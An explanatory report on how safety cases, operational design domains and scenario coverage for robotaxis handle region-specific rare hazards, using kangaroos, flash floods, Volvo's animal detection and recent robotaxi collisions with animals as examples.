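# Region-specific rare hazards and the limits of coverage-based safety cases for autonomous systems

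## What do a safety case, an operating domain and scenario coverage claim?

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drives a vehicle in place of a person. Developers state the conditions in which the system will drive, test it on situations that those conditions can produce, and argue from the results that it is safe enough in those conditions. They limit the claim because no developer can show that such a system is safe everywhere and in all weather. This approach is poorly suited to dangers that are rare in driving data as a whole but recur in particular places or seasons, such as kangaroos, wandering cattle and roads that flood in a cloudburst. Whether the argument can account for these dangers depends on exactly what the developer has claimed.

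This report uses one imaginary example throughout. A company has run robotaxis (driverless taxis) for some years in a few dry, flat American cities and now plans to open in Canberra, the Australian capital. There, its cars could face two hazards they have not encountered before. Kangaroos graze in the bushland reserves between suburbs and cross the roads at dusk, and some low-lying roads can flood after a violent storm.

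### The safety case

Before the service opens, the company has to persuade a regulator, and presumably its own board, that it is safe enough. The safety case is the document that makes this argument. Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, quote the definition from UL 4600, a 2020 standard for the safety of autonomous products. A safety case is a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", and it has to make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for the safety of one system, in one application and one environment. Because the case is specific to an environment, a safety case for Phoenix does not cover Canberra, even if the car and its software are identical.

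A safety case consists of claims, evidence and an argument connecting them. The top claim might be that the robotaxi is safe enough to carry passengers in Canberra under stated conditions. Engineers break it into smaller claims, such as that the car stops for any large obstacle in its lane, until they can check each one directly against evidence such as braking runs on a test track, simulations and road logs. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claims, such as why two hundred braking runs with a foam dummy should indicate how the car will respond to obstacles on real streets.

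Wagner and Carlan point out that such arguments are usually inductive, so the evidence supports the claim without proving it. They call an argument valid if its premises, if true, would give enough confidence in the conclusion, and sound if the premises are also true. The company's old safety case probably contained a premise like "our tests include the kinds of obstacle that occur on these roads". That premise was true at home but may be false in Canberra, which would make the argument unsound even though the vehicle hasn't changed.

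*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) offers a template that divides the top claim in two. The developer argues that the system is safe inside its defined operating context, and argues separately that it remains safe when it goes outside that context. The first argument depends on the developer having found the hazardous situations and dealt with them. The second requires the system to detect that it is leaving the context.

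### The operational design domain

In driving, that context is called the operational design domain, or ODD. The standard definition comes from J3016, a document of the engineering association SAE International, which defines an ODD as the set of operating conditions for which a developer has specifically designed a driving automation system or one of its features. These conditions can include place, weather, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features (Khastgir, 2020, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*). The international standards body ISO (2022) adds in its standard 21448 that "designed" here means "specified". An ODD therefore describes what the developer intends the system to handle, and the safety case has to show that the system does handle it.

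SAE's scale of driving automation runs from level 0 to level 5, and a robotaxi is level 4. It drives with no human ready to take over, but only inside its operational design domain (ODD). A level 5 system would have no such limits.

Khastgir's text, which the British Standards Institution (BSI) published as PAS 1883, sorts operating conditions under three headings, and ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), or ISO 34503, keeps them. BSI (2025) has since rewritten PAS 1883 as a guide to applying the international version. The headings are:

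- **Scenery**, the things that stay in one place: roads, junctions, lane markings, traffic lights, even a bridge that opens for ships.
- **Environmental conditions**, which take in weather, airborne particles, light and data connections.
- **Dynamic elements**, the things that move, including traffic and the vehicle itself.

A first draft of the Canberra ODD might include sealed roads inside a boundary on a map, speed limits up to 80 km/h, day or night, rain below 2.5 mm an hour, and ordinary urban traffic. The draft does not mention kangaroos, so whether they are inside the ODD depends on how unlisted conditions are treated. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) distinguishes permissive definitions, which include everything the author has not excluded, from restrictive ones, which include only what the author has listed. ISO 34503 is permissive about maps,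 so a developer who names a zone as part of the ODD accepts everything inside it apart from explicit exclusions. Broad terms have a similar effect. A developer who writes "rainfall" without a limit accepts every intensity of rain in the standard's list, including downpours.

ISO also uses the term "target operational domain" for the conditions that the vehicle will actually face where it is deployed. It acknowledges that, in practice, no ODD definition will cover everything that occurs in that domain, so the Canberra draft will have gaps however long the company works on it.

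### Scenarios and what "covered" means

An ODD is only a list of conditions, so engineers can't test it directly. They test scenarios, which are sequences of traffic events that unfold from a starting scene. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) sets out the four levels of detail at which engineers usually write scenarios. The examples in the table are invented for Canberra.

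| Level | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A situation in ordinary language | A kangaroo crosses the road ahead of the robotaxi at dusk |
| Abstract | The same situation in machine-readable form, often with terms from a formal vocabulary | Two-lane road; low light; one animal, entering from the left verge |
| Logical | A range for each quantity that can vary | Car at 40–80 km/h; animal 10–60 m ahead, moving at 5–40 km/h |
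| Concrete | One value for each quantity, ready to run | Car at 70 km/h; animal 35 m ahead, moving at 20 km/h |

Each logical scenario defines a region of the ODD, and a concrete scenario is a point in that region. If a scenario described in one sentence of ordinary language has five quantities with ten values each, testing every combination takes 100,000 concrete tests. Testers therefore pick representative ones and report scenario coverage, which is the share of a defined set of scenarios or conditions that their tests have exercised.

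VV Methods, a German industry project on urban driving that Bosch and BMW coordinated, is unusually explicit about the claim behind a coverage figure. *VV Methods Safety Assurance Position Paper* (Galbas, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) proposes to reduce the endless variety of traffic to a large but finite set of logical scenarios, and to argue that this set represents the whole ODD. As a safeguard, it adds a validation step meant to show that no unknown scenarios turn up. The argument depends heavily on this step, which can only find what occurs where and when the engineers look, so validation drives in Munich would not reveal a hazard such as kangaroos.

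Coverage is the fraction of a set of scenarios that has been tested, and the developer chooses the set. If the set contains no large animals, the tests can reach 100 per cent coverage without including one. Zhao and colleagues stress that even for scenarios in the set, full coverage leaves the residual risk unknown. Residual risk is the rate of failure in use that remains after testing and fixes.

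### Known and unknown, safe and hazardous

An autonomous car whose camera and software are working correctly can still hit a kangaroo because nobody designed the system to handle one. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) addresses this kind of harm. One of its examples is an uncommon road sign that the system cannot process because the specification left it out.

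The standard sorts scenarios into four areas by whether the developer knows of the scenario and whether the system behaves hazardously in it. A pedestrian on a marked crossing, for whom the robotaxi reliably stops, is a known and safe scenario. Low sun that blinds a camera is known and hazardous if the engineers have already discovered the problem. The draft version, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), labels known hazardous scenarios Area 2. Area 3 contains hazardous scenarios that nobody has thought of, and the remaining area contains unknown scenarios that the system handles safely. Developers can test Area 2 case by case. For Area 3, they have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable without knowing which scenarios the area contains. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025)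 lists exploratory driving and long-term fleet tests as the recommended methods for this.

"Unknown" here means unknown to the developer. Any Canberra driver could tell the company about kangaroos, but kangaroos may still be in Area 3 because nobody on the company's team has lived in Canberra. Moving them out of Area 3 might take only a phone call to a local insurer. The call would add kangaroos to the list of known hazards, but it would not yet improve the car's braking.

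### How often, as well as what

An ODD lists operating conditions but not their frequencies. Software engineers call the probability distribution over the inputs a system will receive in actual use its operational profile. Zhao and colleagues describe an ODD as an operational profile whose distribution nobody has written down.

Two cities can therefore have identically worded ODDs and differ greatly in risk. Let *e* be the number of times per mile that a robotaxi meets a large animal on the road, and *f* the chance that such a meeting ends in a crash. Large animals then add *e* × *f* crashes per mile. Suppose *f* is one in a hundred. If the cars meet one large animal per million miles in the company's home cities, they will have one such crash per 100 million miles, which no one will notice. If they meet one every thousand miles in Canberra, they will have one per 100,000 miles. The figures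 are made up, but the mechanism is general. Here, the hazard causes a thousand times as many crashes per mile in Canberra, even though the car and the text of the ODD are the same.

A fleet-wide average can hide a high local risk. Betschinske and colleagues distinguish microscopic risk, the risk in a single scene or scenario, from macroscopic risk, the average risk that a system imposes on society. If the company drives one in a thousand of its miles in Canberra, kangaroo crashes there might add only one crash per 100 million miles to the fleet's average, even though the rate in Canberra is one per 100,000 miles.

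### Local hazards

In this report, a local hazard is one that is rare or absent in the data as a whole but occurs regularly in some region or season. The term covers two situations that need different tests.

Kangaroos are common near Canberra, though rare across driving as a whole. The company lacks data on them only because it has driven elsewhere. At the hypothetical rate of one encounter per thousand miles, twenty test cars with safety drivers, each driving 150 miles a day, would have about ninety encounters in a month. The company could therefore collect this data with money and some patience.

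Flash floods are rare even where they occur. They return to the same dips and creek crossings, often in the same season, so they count as local hazards, yet a given street may be under water for only an hour or two a year. A month of test driving will most likely produce no examples, and a year may produce one afternoon of flooding. Engineers therefore have to stage the situation, simulate it, or work from flood maps and other people's records. Floods also arrive in clusters. In the statistical model from the ISO 21448 worked example that Betschinske and colleagues reconstruct, hazardous events are assumed to happen independently of one another and in proportion to the distance driven. Neither assumption describes floods well, because one storm can put deep water in front of a dozen robotaxis within the same half hour, after years with none.

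### Three ways out of the argument

A local hazard can be missing from a safety case for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

An **untested hazard** is one that the developer has included in the ODD but nobody has tested. For example, if the company adds "animals on the road" to its draft ODD, it commits to handling kangaroos. The test team, working from the American scenario library, tests only dogs and deer, yet the coverage report marks "animals" as covered. The safety case then states its claim properly but has no evidence that the system can handle kangaroos. ISO 34503 calls for developers to compare their test scenarios with the ODD, which would expose the gap if the comparison separated animals by species, or at least by size and gait, but not if it put all animals in one category.

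The company might instead leave its draft as it stands, with a boundary on a map and no mention of animals. Under ISO's rule for zones, the kangaroo is inside the ODD, but no attribute describes it, so no one derives a scenario from it and no coverage figure shows that it is missing. Hawkins and colleagues include a region in their diagram for scenarios that lie within the operating domain but that nobody has identified, so the developer has prepared no mitigation for them. They accept that this region can never be empty for an open setting such as a city street.

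This region can also arise when a term seems adequate but leaves out a detail that matters. In one of their examples, an office robot's domain includes "doors" without specifying the material, although its laser sensor may not detect a translucent door. To shrink the region, they recommend review by people with a range of experience and comparison with data from systems in operation. The company in Canberra has hardly any such data before it opens, so it has to rely on the reviewers, who should include locals.

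In the remaining case, the hazard lies outside the ODD, but the vehicle cannot tell that it has left the ODD. If the company excludes standing water deeper than ten centimetres, the robotaxi no longer has to be able to drive through the flood, but it must recognise the limit and fall back, for example by pulling over. Hawkins and colleagues say that a vehicle cannot recognise the boundary perfectly, and that engineers will often have to measure something else instead. In their example, a car with a rainfall limit in its ODD relies on the sensor that controls its windscreen wipers. This is acceptable in this case because the wipers switch to their rapid setting before the rain reaches the limit.

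The car has no such stand-in for water on the road. A camera shows the water's surface but not its depth, and the wiper sensor may read dry because the rain can have fallen upstream an hour earlier. If the car classifies the flood as a wet road, it never begins the fallback manoeuvre, however well the company has tested that manoeuvre. The other half of the safety case then fails, the claim that the system stays safe outside its domain.

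The same hazard can move from one of these groups to another when someone edits the ODD. If the ODD lists "animals", the kangaroo is an untested hazard until the team tests it. If the ODD gives only a map boundary, the kangaroo is an undescribed hazard. If the company adopts a restrictive definition that lists only cars, cyclists and pedestrians, the kangaroo falls outside the ODD, and the car has to recognise that the shape on the verge is none of those three, which may be as hard as recognising a kangaroo. A reviewer who finds that a new draft has removed a hazard from the ODD should therefore ask how the vehicle will detect when it has met that hazard.

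## Why do driving systems that handle some animals fail on others?

Volvo ran into a real version of the Canberra problem in 2015. It had developed Large Animal Detection, which looks for big animals on the road, warns the driver and brakes if a collision is close. According to the BBC's *Volvo's driverless cars 'confused' by kangaroos*, the 2017 S90 and XC90 had the function, which was meant to detect deer, elk and caribou. Volvo's engineers had worked on moose, reindeer and cows in Sweden. In October 2015, a team went to the Tidbinbilla Nature Reserve, near Canberra, to film kangaroos at the roadside. Volvo said at the time that kangaroos are smaller than the Swedish animals and behave more erratically, so the engineers needed to calibrate the technology on real ones.

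### A moose detector meets kangaroos

About eighteen months later the team was still working on the problem. David Pickett, technical manager of Volvo Australia, described two difficulties to the Australian broadcaster ABC News (2017), one of which was hopping. The system used the ground as a reference point for distance, and a kangaroo leaves the ground when it hops. "When it's in the air it actually looks like it's further away," Pickett said, and when it lands it looks closer.

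The other difficulty came earlier, when the software had to recognise that the object at the roadside was a kangaroo. Pickett compared this with recognising people, who vary in height and clothing but walk in a similar way. A kangaroo's outline changes depending on whether it is sitting, standing or moving.

Pickett told ABC News that the problem would not delay driverless cars in Australia, though it had to be solved before they arrived. Kevin McCann, who ran Volvo's Australian business, told the Guardian that any company working on autonomous cars would have to do the same development work. The Verge's *Volvo’s self-driving cars are having trouble recognizing kangaroos* repeats his remark. McCann added that Volvo called the project small animal detection.

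McCann's reply is mostly fair, because development testing is for finding weaknesses, and Volvo looked for one and found it. But Volvo found it because it had decided to send people to a place with kangaroos, not because the Swedish tests had prompted it to look.

Volvo announced its detection system as driver assistance, but much of the press reported it as a story about self-driving cars. In the announcement, Martin Magnusson, a senior safety engineer, said the technology was not designed to take responsibility away from drivers. The car would warn an inattentive driver and eventually brake hard. SiliconANGLE (2017) placed the system in Volvo's "self-driving car". Just Auto wrote of autonomous prototypes, although the same article described the technology as an evolution of City Safety, the emergency-braking system already fitted to Volvo's production cars.

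The distinction between driver assistance and a robotaxi matters for a safety case because a driver who is watching the road may brake for a kangaroo that the system misses. A robotaxi has no such driver, so the same detection rate produces more crashes. Volvo's difficulty with kangaroos is good evidence that a detector can fail on a new kind of animal, but weak evidence of how often a robotaxi with different sensors would hit one.

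Even the claim that Volvo's system handled moose needs qualifying. According to Volvo Cars' *Detecting obstructions with City Safety*, in the owner's manual for the 2017 S90, the function needs a clear view of the animal's outline, straight from the side, with the animal moving normally for its kind. It also warns that the system cannot detect large animals in every situation, and gives as examples animals seen from the front or rear, animals with little contrast against the background, animals that are running or moving quickly, and small animals such as dogs and cats. Volvo Cars' *Detection of obstacles with City Safety*, a support page for the V90, lists the same limits.

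Volvo's promise therefore excluded galloping moose and nearly all moving kangaroos. The system handled large animals standing or walking slowly across the car's path in reasonable light. Someone who ticked "animals" in a coverage report after reading only the name "Large Animal Detection" would have credited the system with much more. The function is also not available in all markets, according to a footnote in Volvo Cars' *Large animals*, from an XC90 manual.

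### Judging distance from the ground

The hopping error follows from geometry. A single camera measures only the direction light arrives from, so software has to infer an object's distance from something else. On a flat road, it can use the point where the object touches the ground.

If a camera sits at height *H* above a flat road and an animal stands a distance *d* ahead, the line from the camera to the animal's feet slopes down at an angle *θ*, where tan *θ* = *H*/*d*. The camera's height is known, and the software can measure *θ* from the position of the feet in the picture, so it can calculate *d* = *H*/tan *θ*. The lower the feet appear in the picture, the closer the animal is.

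Now let the animal jump, so that its feet are a height *h* above the road. The line from the camera slopes down less steeply, with tan *θ* = (*H* − *h*)/*d*. If the software still assumes that the feet are on the ground, it calculates an apparent distance of

*d*′ = *H*/tan *θ* = *dH*/(*H* − *h*).

With the camera at 1.3 metres, the feet at 0.5 metres and the animal 40 metres away, the apparent distance is 40 × 1.3/0.8 = 65 metres. When the animal lands, the estimate falls back to the true distance. The error grows quickly with the height of the jump:

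| Height of the feet above the road | Apparent distance of an animal 40 m away |
|---|---|
| 0 m | 40 m |
| 0.1 m | 43 m |
| 0.3 m | 52 m |
| 0.5 m | 65 m |
| 0.8 m | 104 m |
| 1.0 m | 173 m |

This is a simplified model of one camera on a flat road. Volvo's system also had a radar in the grille, which measures distance from the time its signal takes to return, so a hop does not cause the same error in its reading. Volvo said the radar scanned for moving objects, while the camera detected their direction and helped the computer select a response. Pickett did not say how much the system relied on the radar's distance compared with the camera's. The model explains the kind of error he reported, but it is not a measurement of his car.

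The rapid change in the estimated distance may cause more trouble than the size of the error. An object takes about 0.32 seconds to fall half a metre, so a hop of that height lasts about 0.64 seconds. If a car approaches at 70 km/h while a kangaroo hops straight across the road, and the animal is 46 metres away at take-off, it will be 40 metres away at the top of the hop and 34 metres away on landing. Software that assumes the animal is on the ground will place it 65 metres away at the top of the hop. The animal will therefore appear to move away at over 200 km/h and then approach at about 350 km/h.

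No animal moves like that, and tracking software commonly discards objects whose motion is physically implausible, because otherwise the car would brake hard for reflections and other false detections. Volvo's software may have dropped kangaroos for this reason, though that is a guess, and the same problem applies to any system that relies on steady tracks. A moose standing on a bank half a metre above the road would cause the same 65-metre reading, but the reading would shrink smoothly as the car approached, so the software would have no reason to discard it.

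The assumption that an animal's feet are on the ground was nearly true of every animal Volvo had used. Gilboy (2017), in *Volvo's Self-Driving Cars Can't Understand Kangaroos*, points out that moose stay roughly level with the surface they walk on, which hid the weakness. Another thousand encounters with moose would not have exposed it, because the tests would still have included no animal with its feet well off the ground.

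### Kangaroo detection since 2015

Recognising kangaroos in pictures has proved tractable. In *Detecting Kangaroos in the Wild*, Zhang, Wiliem and colleagues (2015) built a detector for wildlife surveys, starting with 1,900 cropped images from pictures taken in several Queensland national parks. They then ran it on 4,000 frames from four places and found that kangaroos were most active in the early evening and at night. This is a problem for cars that rely on cameras, which work less well in low light.

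*Effective Vehicle-Based Kangaroo Detection for Collision Warning Systems Using Region-Based Convolutional Networks* (Saleh, Hossny and Nahavandi, 2018) describes detecting kangaroos from the vehicle itself. Networks of this type pick out the regions of an image that might contain an object and then classify each region. This deals with Pickett's second difficulty, the changing outline, provided that the training images include kangaroos in enough different postures. A classifier does not by itself determine how far away the animal is, so a system could label a kangaroo correctly and still place it 25 metres too far away.

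Carmakers have been slower to turn such research into products. The nearest product is from Mahindra, an Indian manufacturer that sells cars that use five radars and a camera to warn and brake for cattle. *Mahindra’s ADAS can detect cattle, could it work for kangaroos in Australia?* (Megan C, 2026) reports that the function took about three years to develop and identifies a cow at least 100 cm tall and 50 cm wide. Binoy Paul, the engineer who led the work, sees no fundamental obstacle to adapting it to kangaroos, but Mahindra has not announced such a version. The size threshold shows how closely the current version is tailored to cattle, since a kangaroo leaning forward to graze could easily be under a metre tall.

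In August 2026 Volvo Cars introduced a Large Animal Alert, which lets a car that detects an animal on or near the road warn drivers further back. The company's list of places where it would be available included Europe, the United States and Canada, but not Australia.

Safety ratings may partly explain the slow progress. ANCAP awards star ratings to new cars in Australia and New Zealand, and the braking tests it describes on its website use other cars, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. A manufacturer that spent three years developing kangaroo detection would apparently gain nothing in those tests.

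*Animal Warning System That May Save Lives Begins Trial on Australian Highway* (Vázquez, 2026) describes a trial that puts animal detection at the roadside instead of in the car. Heat-sensing and optical cameras watch the verges along 300 metres of the Monaro Highway, south of Canberra. When software detects a kangaroo, deer, wombat or other wild animal, a sign lights up to warn approaching drivers. The system protects only those 300 metres, but it avoids part of Volvo's problem because the software can learn one stretch of ground from a fixed camera, and a warm animal stands out against that ground in the dark.

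Roadside measures that work in one region may also not work in another. A witness told the Parliament of Victoria (2025) that foreign studies of ways to reduce collisions cover different animals from those most common on Australian roads. The witness considered these studies a place to start, but said any measure Australia adopted would have to be tested there.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a partly automated system that steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver remains responsible, reached Australia in late 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Full Self Driving Supervised (FSDS) in the Australian Regions* (2026). In *We took a self-driving car on the road for 100 days*, Zheng (2026), a professor of civil engineering, describes using it daily in Queensland. He and his colleagues recorded more than 500 safety-critical events and intervened on every trip.

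Zheng does not mention animals among the problems he describes. The team had to intervene at more than 90 per cent of time-restricted speed limits, such as those outside schools, and the car also struggled with railway crossings, merging lanes and complex roundabouts. He concludes that everyday failures deserve attention before rare ones. He is probably right if the aim is to reduce total crashes in Queensland, because an error at a school zone can recur every weekday. But the lack of reported animal problems is weak evidence that the system copes with kangaroos without knowing how often the car met one, and a hundred days of mostly suburban driving may include few close encounters.

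### Four ways to hit an animal

A driving system can fail to handle an animal in different ways. In the Volvo case the fault was in perception, but a car can also perceive an animal correctly and still hit it.

A **failure to detect** means the system never registered the animal, or registered it too late or in the wrong place. Low contrast, unfamiliar shapes and the hopping error can all cause this.

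Small animals are especially likely to be **hidden from sensors close to the car**. Sensors on the roof and bumpers point outwards, so a cat under the chassis may be hidden from all of them. To respond properly, the software has to keep a record that an animal went under the car and has not come out.

In a **wrong response**, the system detects something but does the wrong thing. Whether a response is wrong depends partly on policy. Aaron Steinfeld, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Smithsonian magazine for *Will Driverless Cars Mean Less Roadkill?* that automated cars use "cost maps", which assign a cost to hitting each nearby object. The cost would be very high for a pedestrian or a lorry, but too low for a squirrel to justify a swerve. A car that runs over a squirrel may therefore be doing what its designers intended.

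Finally, there may be **too little distance to stop**, however good the software is. Volvo put the reaction time of its system at 0.05 seconds after detection, against about 1.2 seconds for a person. If the car then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, it needs roughly these distances:

| Speed | System reacting in 0.05 s | Driver reacting in 1.2 s |
|---|---|---|
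| 40 km/h | 9 m | 22 m |
| 70 km/h | 28 m | 50 m |
| 100 km/h | 57 m | 88 m |

In the Canberra test from the previous section, the car is travelling at 70 km/h and the kangaroo is 35 metres ahead. An attentive person could not stop in time, while the automated system could stop with seven metres to spare. But if the system disregards the animal for one hop, the car covers 12 metres in that time and has only 23 left. If the kangaroo then landed and froze in the lane, the car would hit it at about 30 km/h. A crash report that covers only the last two seconds might list the shortage of distance and miss the perception fault that caused it.

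Sometimes a car hits an animal without any earlier fault in its driving system. An animal running at 40 km/h from a verge three metres away reaches the lane in about a quarter of a second. Fraser Shilling, who directs a project that records roadkill in California, asked in the Smithsonian article whether it matters how perfect the car is if the animal sprints out too late for it to stop. Predicting the animal's movement offers limited help. Erik Coelingh, then a senior engineer at Volvo, said in the same article that the company could only extrapolate roughly from a moose's present position and speed, and had to assume that a standing animal would stay still.

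Driving more slowly helps, and Coelingh named it as the first step. Slowing from 70 to 40 km/h cuts the automated car's stopping distance by two thirds. But the car has to slow down before it detects the animal, so its designers need to know where and when animals are likely.

### Cats, dogs and a duck

Robotaxis now drive enough miles in American cities that they sometimes hit animals. The best-known case is KitKat, a cat that lived at a shop in San Francisco. A car belonging to Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, killed it late one night in October 2025. Waymo said the cat had darted under the vehicle as the vehicle pulled away from a stop.

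If that is right, the main failure was that the car lost sight of what was close to it. Better long-range vision would not have saved KitKat, and stopping distance was not the problem, since the car was barely moving. The case also shows the limits of adding sensors. IT之家's *马斯克：Robotaxi夜间运营延长至23点* (2026) notes that a Waymo car killed the cat even though Waymo uses lidar, which measures distance with its own laser light and so works in the dark.

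A month later another Waymo car hit a dog in San Francisco. The collision doesn't show whether or when the car detected the dog. The same is true of a dog that a Tesla robotaxi hit in Austin, Texas, in September 2025. According to IT之家's summary of Tesla's report to the regulator, the dog ran suddenly into the road and then ran off with no visible injury. "Suddenly" could mean that the dog's movement left the car too little distance to stop, or that the system detected the dog late. The sensor log would be needed to tell which.

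In the spring of 2026, a car operated by Avride, which tests self-driving technology in Austin, ran over a duck nesting near the lake in Mueller Lake Park. Landymore (2026), in *Self-Driving Car Runs Down Mother Duck Taking Care of Her Eggs*, quotes a resident who said that the car did not slow down and that someone was in the driver's seat with their hands off the wheel. Avride cited the vehicle's data to dispute the resident's claim that the car had ignored a stop sign. It opened an investigation and temporarily kept its cars off the roads around the lake.

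The vehicle may not have slowed down because it failed to detect the duck, which is low and small. An equally plausible explanation is that the software recognised a small animal but gave it little weight in the cost map. The first problem calls for better perception, and the second for a change of policy. The person in the seat did not prevent the collision either, so a human back-up does not guarantee protection against this kind of hazard.

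Avride's street exclusion works under either explanation, which is presumably why the company could adopt it before finishing the investigation. But it narrows the ODD only at that location, so it did not make ducks at Austin's other ponds any safer.

Tesla has restricted when its robotaxis run instead of which streets they use. Its Austin service opened in June 2025 with hours of 6 a.m. to midnight, and Tesla later moved closing time to 10 p.m. At the start of October 2026, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, announced an 11 p.m. closing time. He said the main remaining problem was pets that are hard to see at night, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark" (Potter, *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*).

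Musk has said that Tesla's robotaxis still cannot reliably detect pets at night. The cars rely on cameras and have no lidar or radar, and a camera needs some contrast between the animal and the road. Musk maintains that cameras can see very well in the dark if the software works from the raw count of photons reaching the sensor. Waymo, by contrast, uses all three kinds of sensor. Popa (2026), in *Musk says Tesla's robotaxis still cannot reliably see pets at night*, counts 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars on each of Waymo's newest cars, which run around the clock.

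The sun sets in Austin at about 7 p.m. in early October, so a service that stops at 10 p.m. still drives for about three hours after sunset. The limit reduces how often the cars meet dark animals on dark roads, but it doesn't help a car that meets one at 9 p.m. Tesla also soon extended the hours. *Tesla estende Cybercab até meia-noite em Austin* (Rockweew, 2026) reported on 17 October that the service would run until midnight, and on 23 October *Tesla leva robô-táxi ao autódromo de Austin para o GP de F1* (Rockweew, 2026) gave the closing time as 1 a.m. Either the software improved quickly or Tesla decided to accept more of the risk. A safety case would have to establish which, and the timetable alone is not enough evidence to do so.

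| Case | What probably went wrong | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo test cars and kangaroos, 2015–17 | Failure to detect: wrong distance, unfamiliar outline | How far the radar corrected the camera |
| KitKat, Waymo, October 2025 | Loss of sight close to the car | Whether the car had registered the cat beforehand |
| Dog in San Francisco, Waymo, November 2025 | Unclear | When the car detected the dog, if it did |
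| Dog in Austin, Tesla, September 2025 | Perhaps too little distance | Whether earlier detection was possible |
| Duck in Austin, Avride, spring 2026 | Failure to detect, or a deliberately low priority | Which of the two |
| Tesla's night limit, October 2026 | Failure to detect at low contrast, by Musk's account | Why the hours could grow so soon afterwards |

Most of these animals were familiar ones. Every developer knows about cats and dogs, and cars meet them in their home cities. The kangaroo was a local hazard in the sense used here, whereas the grey kitten was an ordinary one that the light made difficult to detect. Adding kangaroos to the training data in response to Volvo's experience would address only one species. It would not help with a cat that has disappeared under the car, or change a policy that puts avoiding a hard stop ahead of avoiding a duck. Detecting solid obstacles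 without identifying them, which a later section discusses, would help with unfamiliar shapes but would not solve the problems with the cat and the duck.

### Danger to people and harm to animals

A safety case is normally about harm to people, and most collisions with animals don't hurt people. Smithsonian magazine reported that hundreds of millions of animals die on American roads every year, most of them too small to damage a car. Drivers hit about 1.25 million deer in 2014, at a cost of about four billion dollars, or $3,200 a crash. About 200 people a year died in collisions with wildlife. That is roughly one human death for every 6,000 deer crashes, or a little less because some of the deaths involved other animals.

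Swerving to avoid an animal can be more dangerous than hitting it, because the car may leave the road or meet oncoming traffic. The World Economic Forum's *Kangaroos are confusing self-driving cars* reprints advice from the Australian motoring organisation NRMA that drivers should brake for an animal but not swerve. A robotaxi that brakes in a straight line and still hits a kangaroo has therefore followed good advice, and a safety case could count the event as a success for the passengers.

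The two kinds of harm are harder to separate in perception. Volvo's S90 manual says that the system cannot detect pedestrians under 80 cm tall, and that poor contrast with the background can delay or prevent a warning. It gives similar limits for animals. A system that misses a grey cat on grey tarmac may also have trouble detecting a person in dark clothes who has fallen in the road. Harmless animal collisions can therefore be useful warnings of rarer and worse ones. Potter reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating 3.2 million Teslas over crashes in poor visibility, so the American regulator seems to see a similar connection, or is at least interested in the same weakness.

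Official crash reports are a poor source of such warnings because they can omit collisions with animals. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes that happen while an automated system is driving or shortly after it stops driving. Since June 2025, companies have had to report a driverless-car crash without injuries only if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000. The threshold is higher for crashes involving driver assistance, which must be reported after events such as a death, a trip to hospital or an inflated airbag.

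A collision with a deer that crumples the bonnet will meet the reporting threshold for driverless cars, but hitting a duck almost certainly won't, nor will hitting most cats. If a car with driver assistance hits the same deer, the collision may go unreported if nobody is hurt and the airbags don't deploy. Any count of animal collisions in this data is therefore a minimum, biased towards large animals and driverless fleets. The data also omits near misses and the number of miles driven past animals without incident. If one company reports more collisions with dogs than another, it may have worse software, more miles in neighbourhoods with dogs, or a more cautious legal department.

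Australian figures have a similar gap. EIANZ, an association of environmental professionals in Australia and New Zealand, cites an estimate from the insurance group IAG that ten million animals die on Australia's roads each year. The usual counts of kangaroo collisions are about 20,000. Even allowing for error in both numbers, hundreds of animals die for every recorded collision.

### How exposure varies by place and season

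Reported numbers of kangaroo strikes differ by source. Volvo's 2015 announcement cited NRMA figures of more than 20,000 strikes a year and over 75 million Australian dollars in insurance claims. Two years later, ABC News cited an NRMA figure of more than 16,000 strikes. Megan C reports over 15,000 animal claims to NRMA Insurance in 2025, of which 84 per cent, or about 12,600, involved kangaroos. The number of claims an insurer receives also depends on how many customers it has, so the fall does not prove that the roads have become safer.

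Smithsonian magazine reported about 20 moose crashes a day in Sweden, or 7,300 a year. Based on the populations of the time, that is roughly 0.7 moose crashes per thousand people, compared with 0.8 kangaroo crashes in Australia and nearly 4 deer crashes in the United States. The sources counted in different ways, and miles driven would be a better divisor than people, but Australia does not look unusual for the number of large animals that cars hit. The animal differs between the three countries, and so do the assumptions about shape and movement that engineers can safely build into a detector.

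National averages also hide the high-risk places that matter most to a company choosing where to operate. ABC News attributed nearly 1,000 of the 16,000 kangaroo collisions to Canberra, about 6 per cent, although the city has less than 2 per cent of Australia's people. (Just Auto assigned the thousand to the Tidbinbilla reserve alone, which must be a mistake.) Canberra therefore had three or four times the national rate per resident. The NRMA is based in New South Wales and Canberra, so its figures probably exaggerate the difference, but the difference is large and fits Canberra's reputation as the country's worst spot for kangaroo collisions.

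Within a region, the risk depends on how the animals live. The review *Roads and macropods*, which covers kangaroos, wallabies and their relatives (about fifty species in Australia), distinguishes animals that migrate from those that stay in a home range split by a road. Migrating animals have to cross many roads to reach seasonal breeding grounds, so their crossings are concentrated at one time of year, while resident animals can cross at the same spots almost daily.

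Developers could use such patterns. Andy Alden of the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, who had studied roadside animals with Toyota, told Smithsonian magazine that their movements were too inconclusive to predict. But he thought software could still account for the time of day, the season, the road's width, its traffic and the land beside it. A robotaxi in Canberra could slow down at dusk on roads next to the reserves, before its sensors detected a kangaroo.

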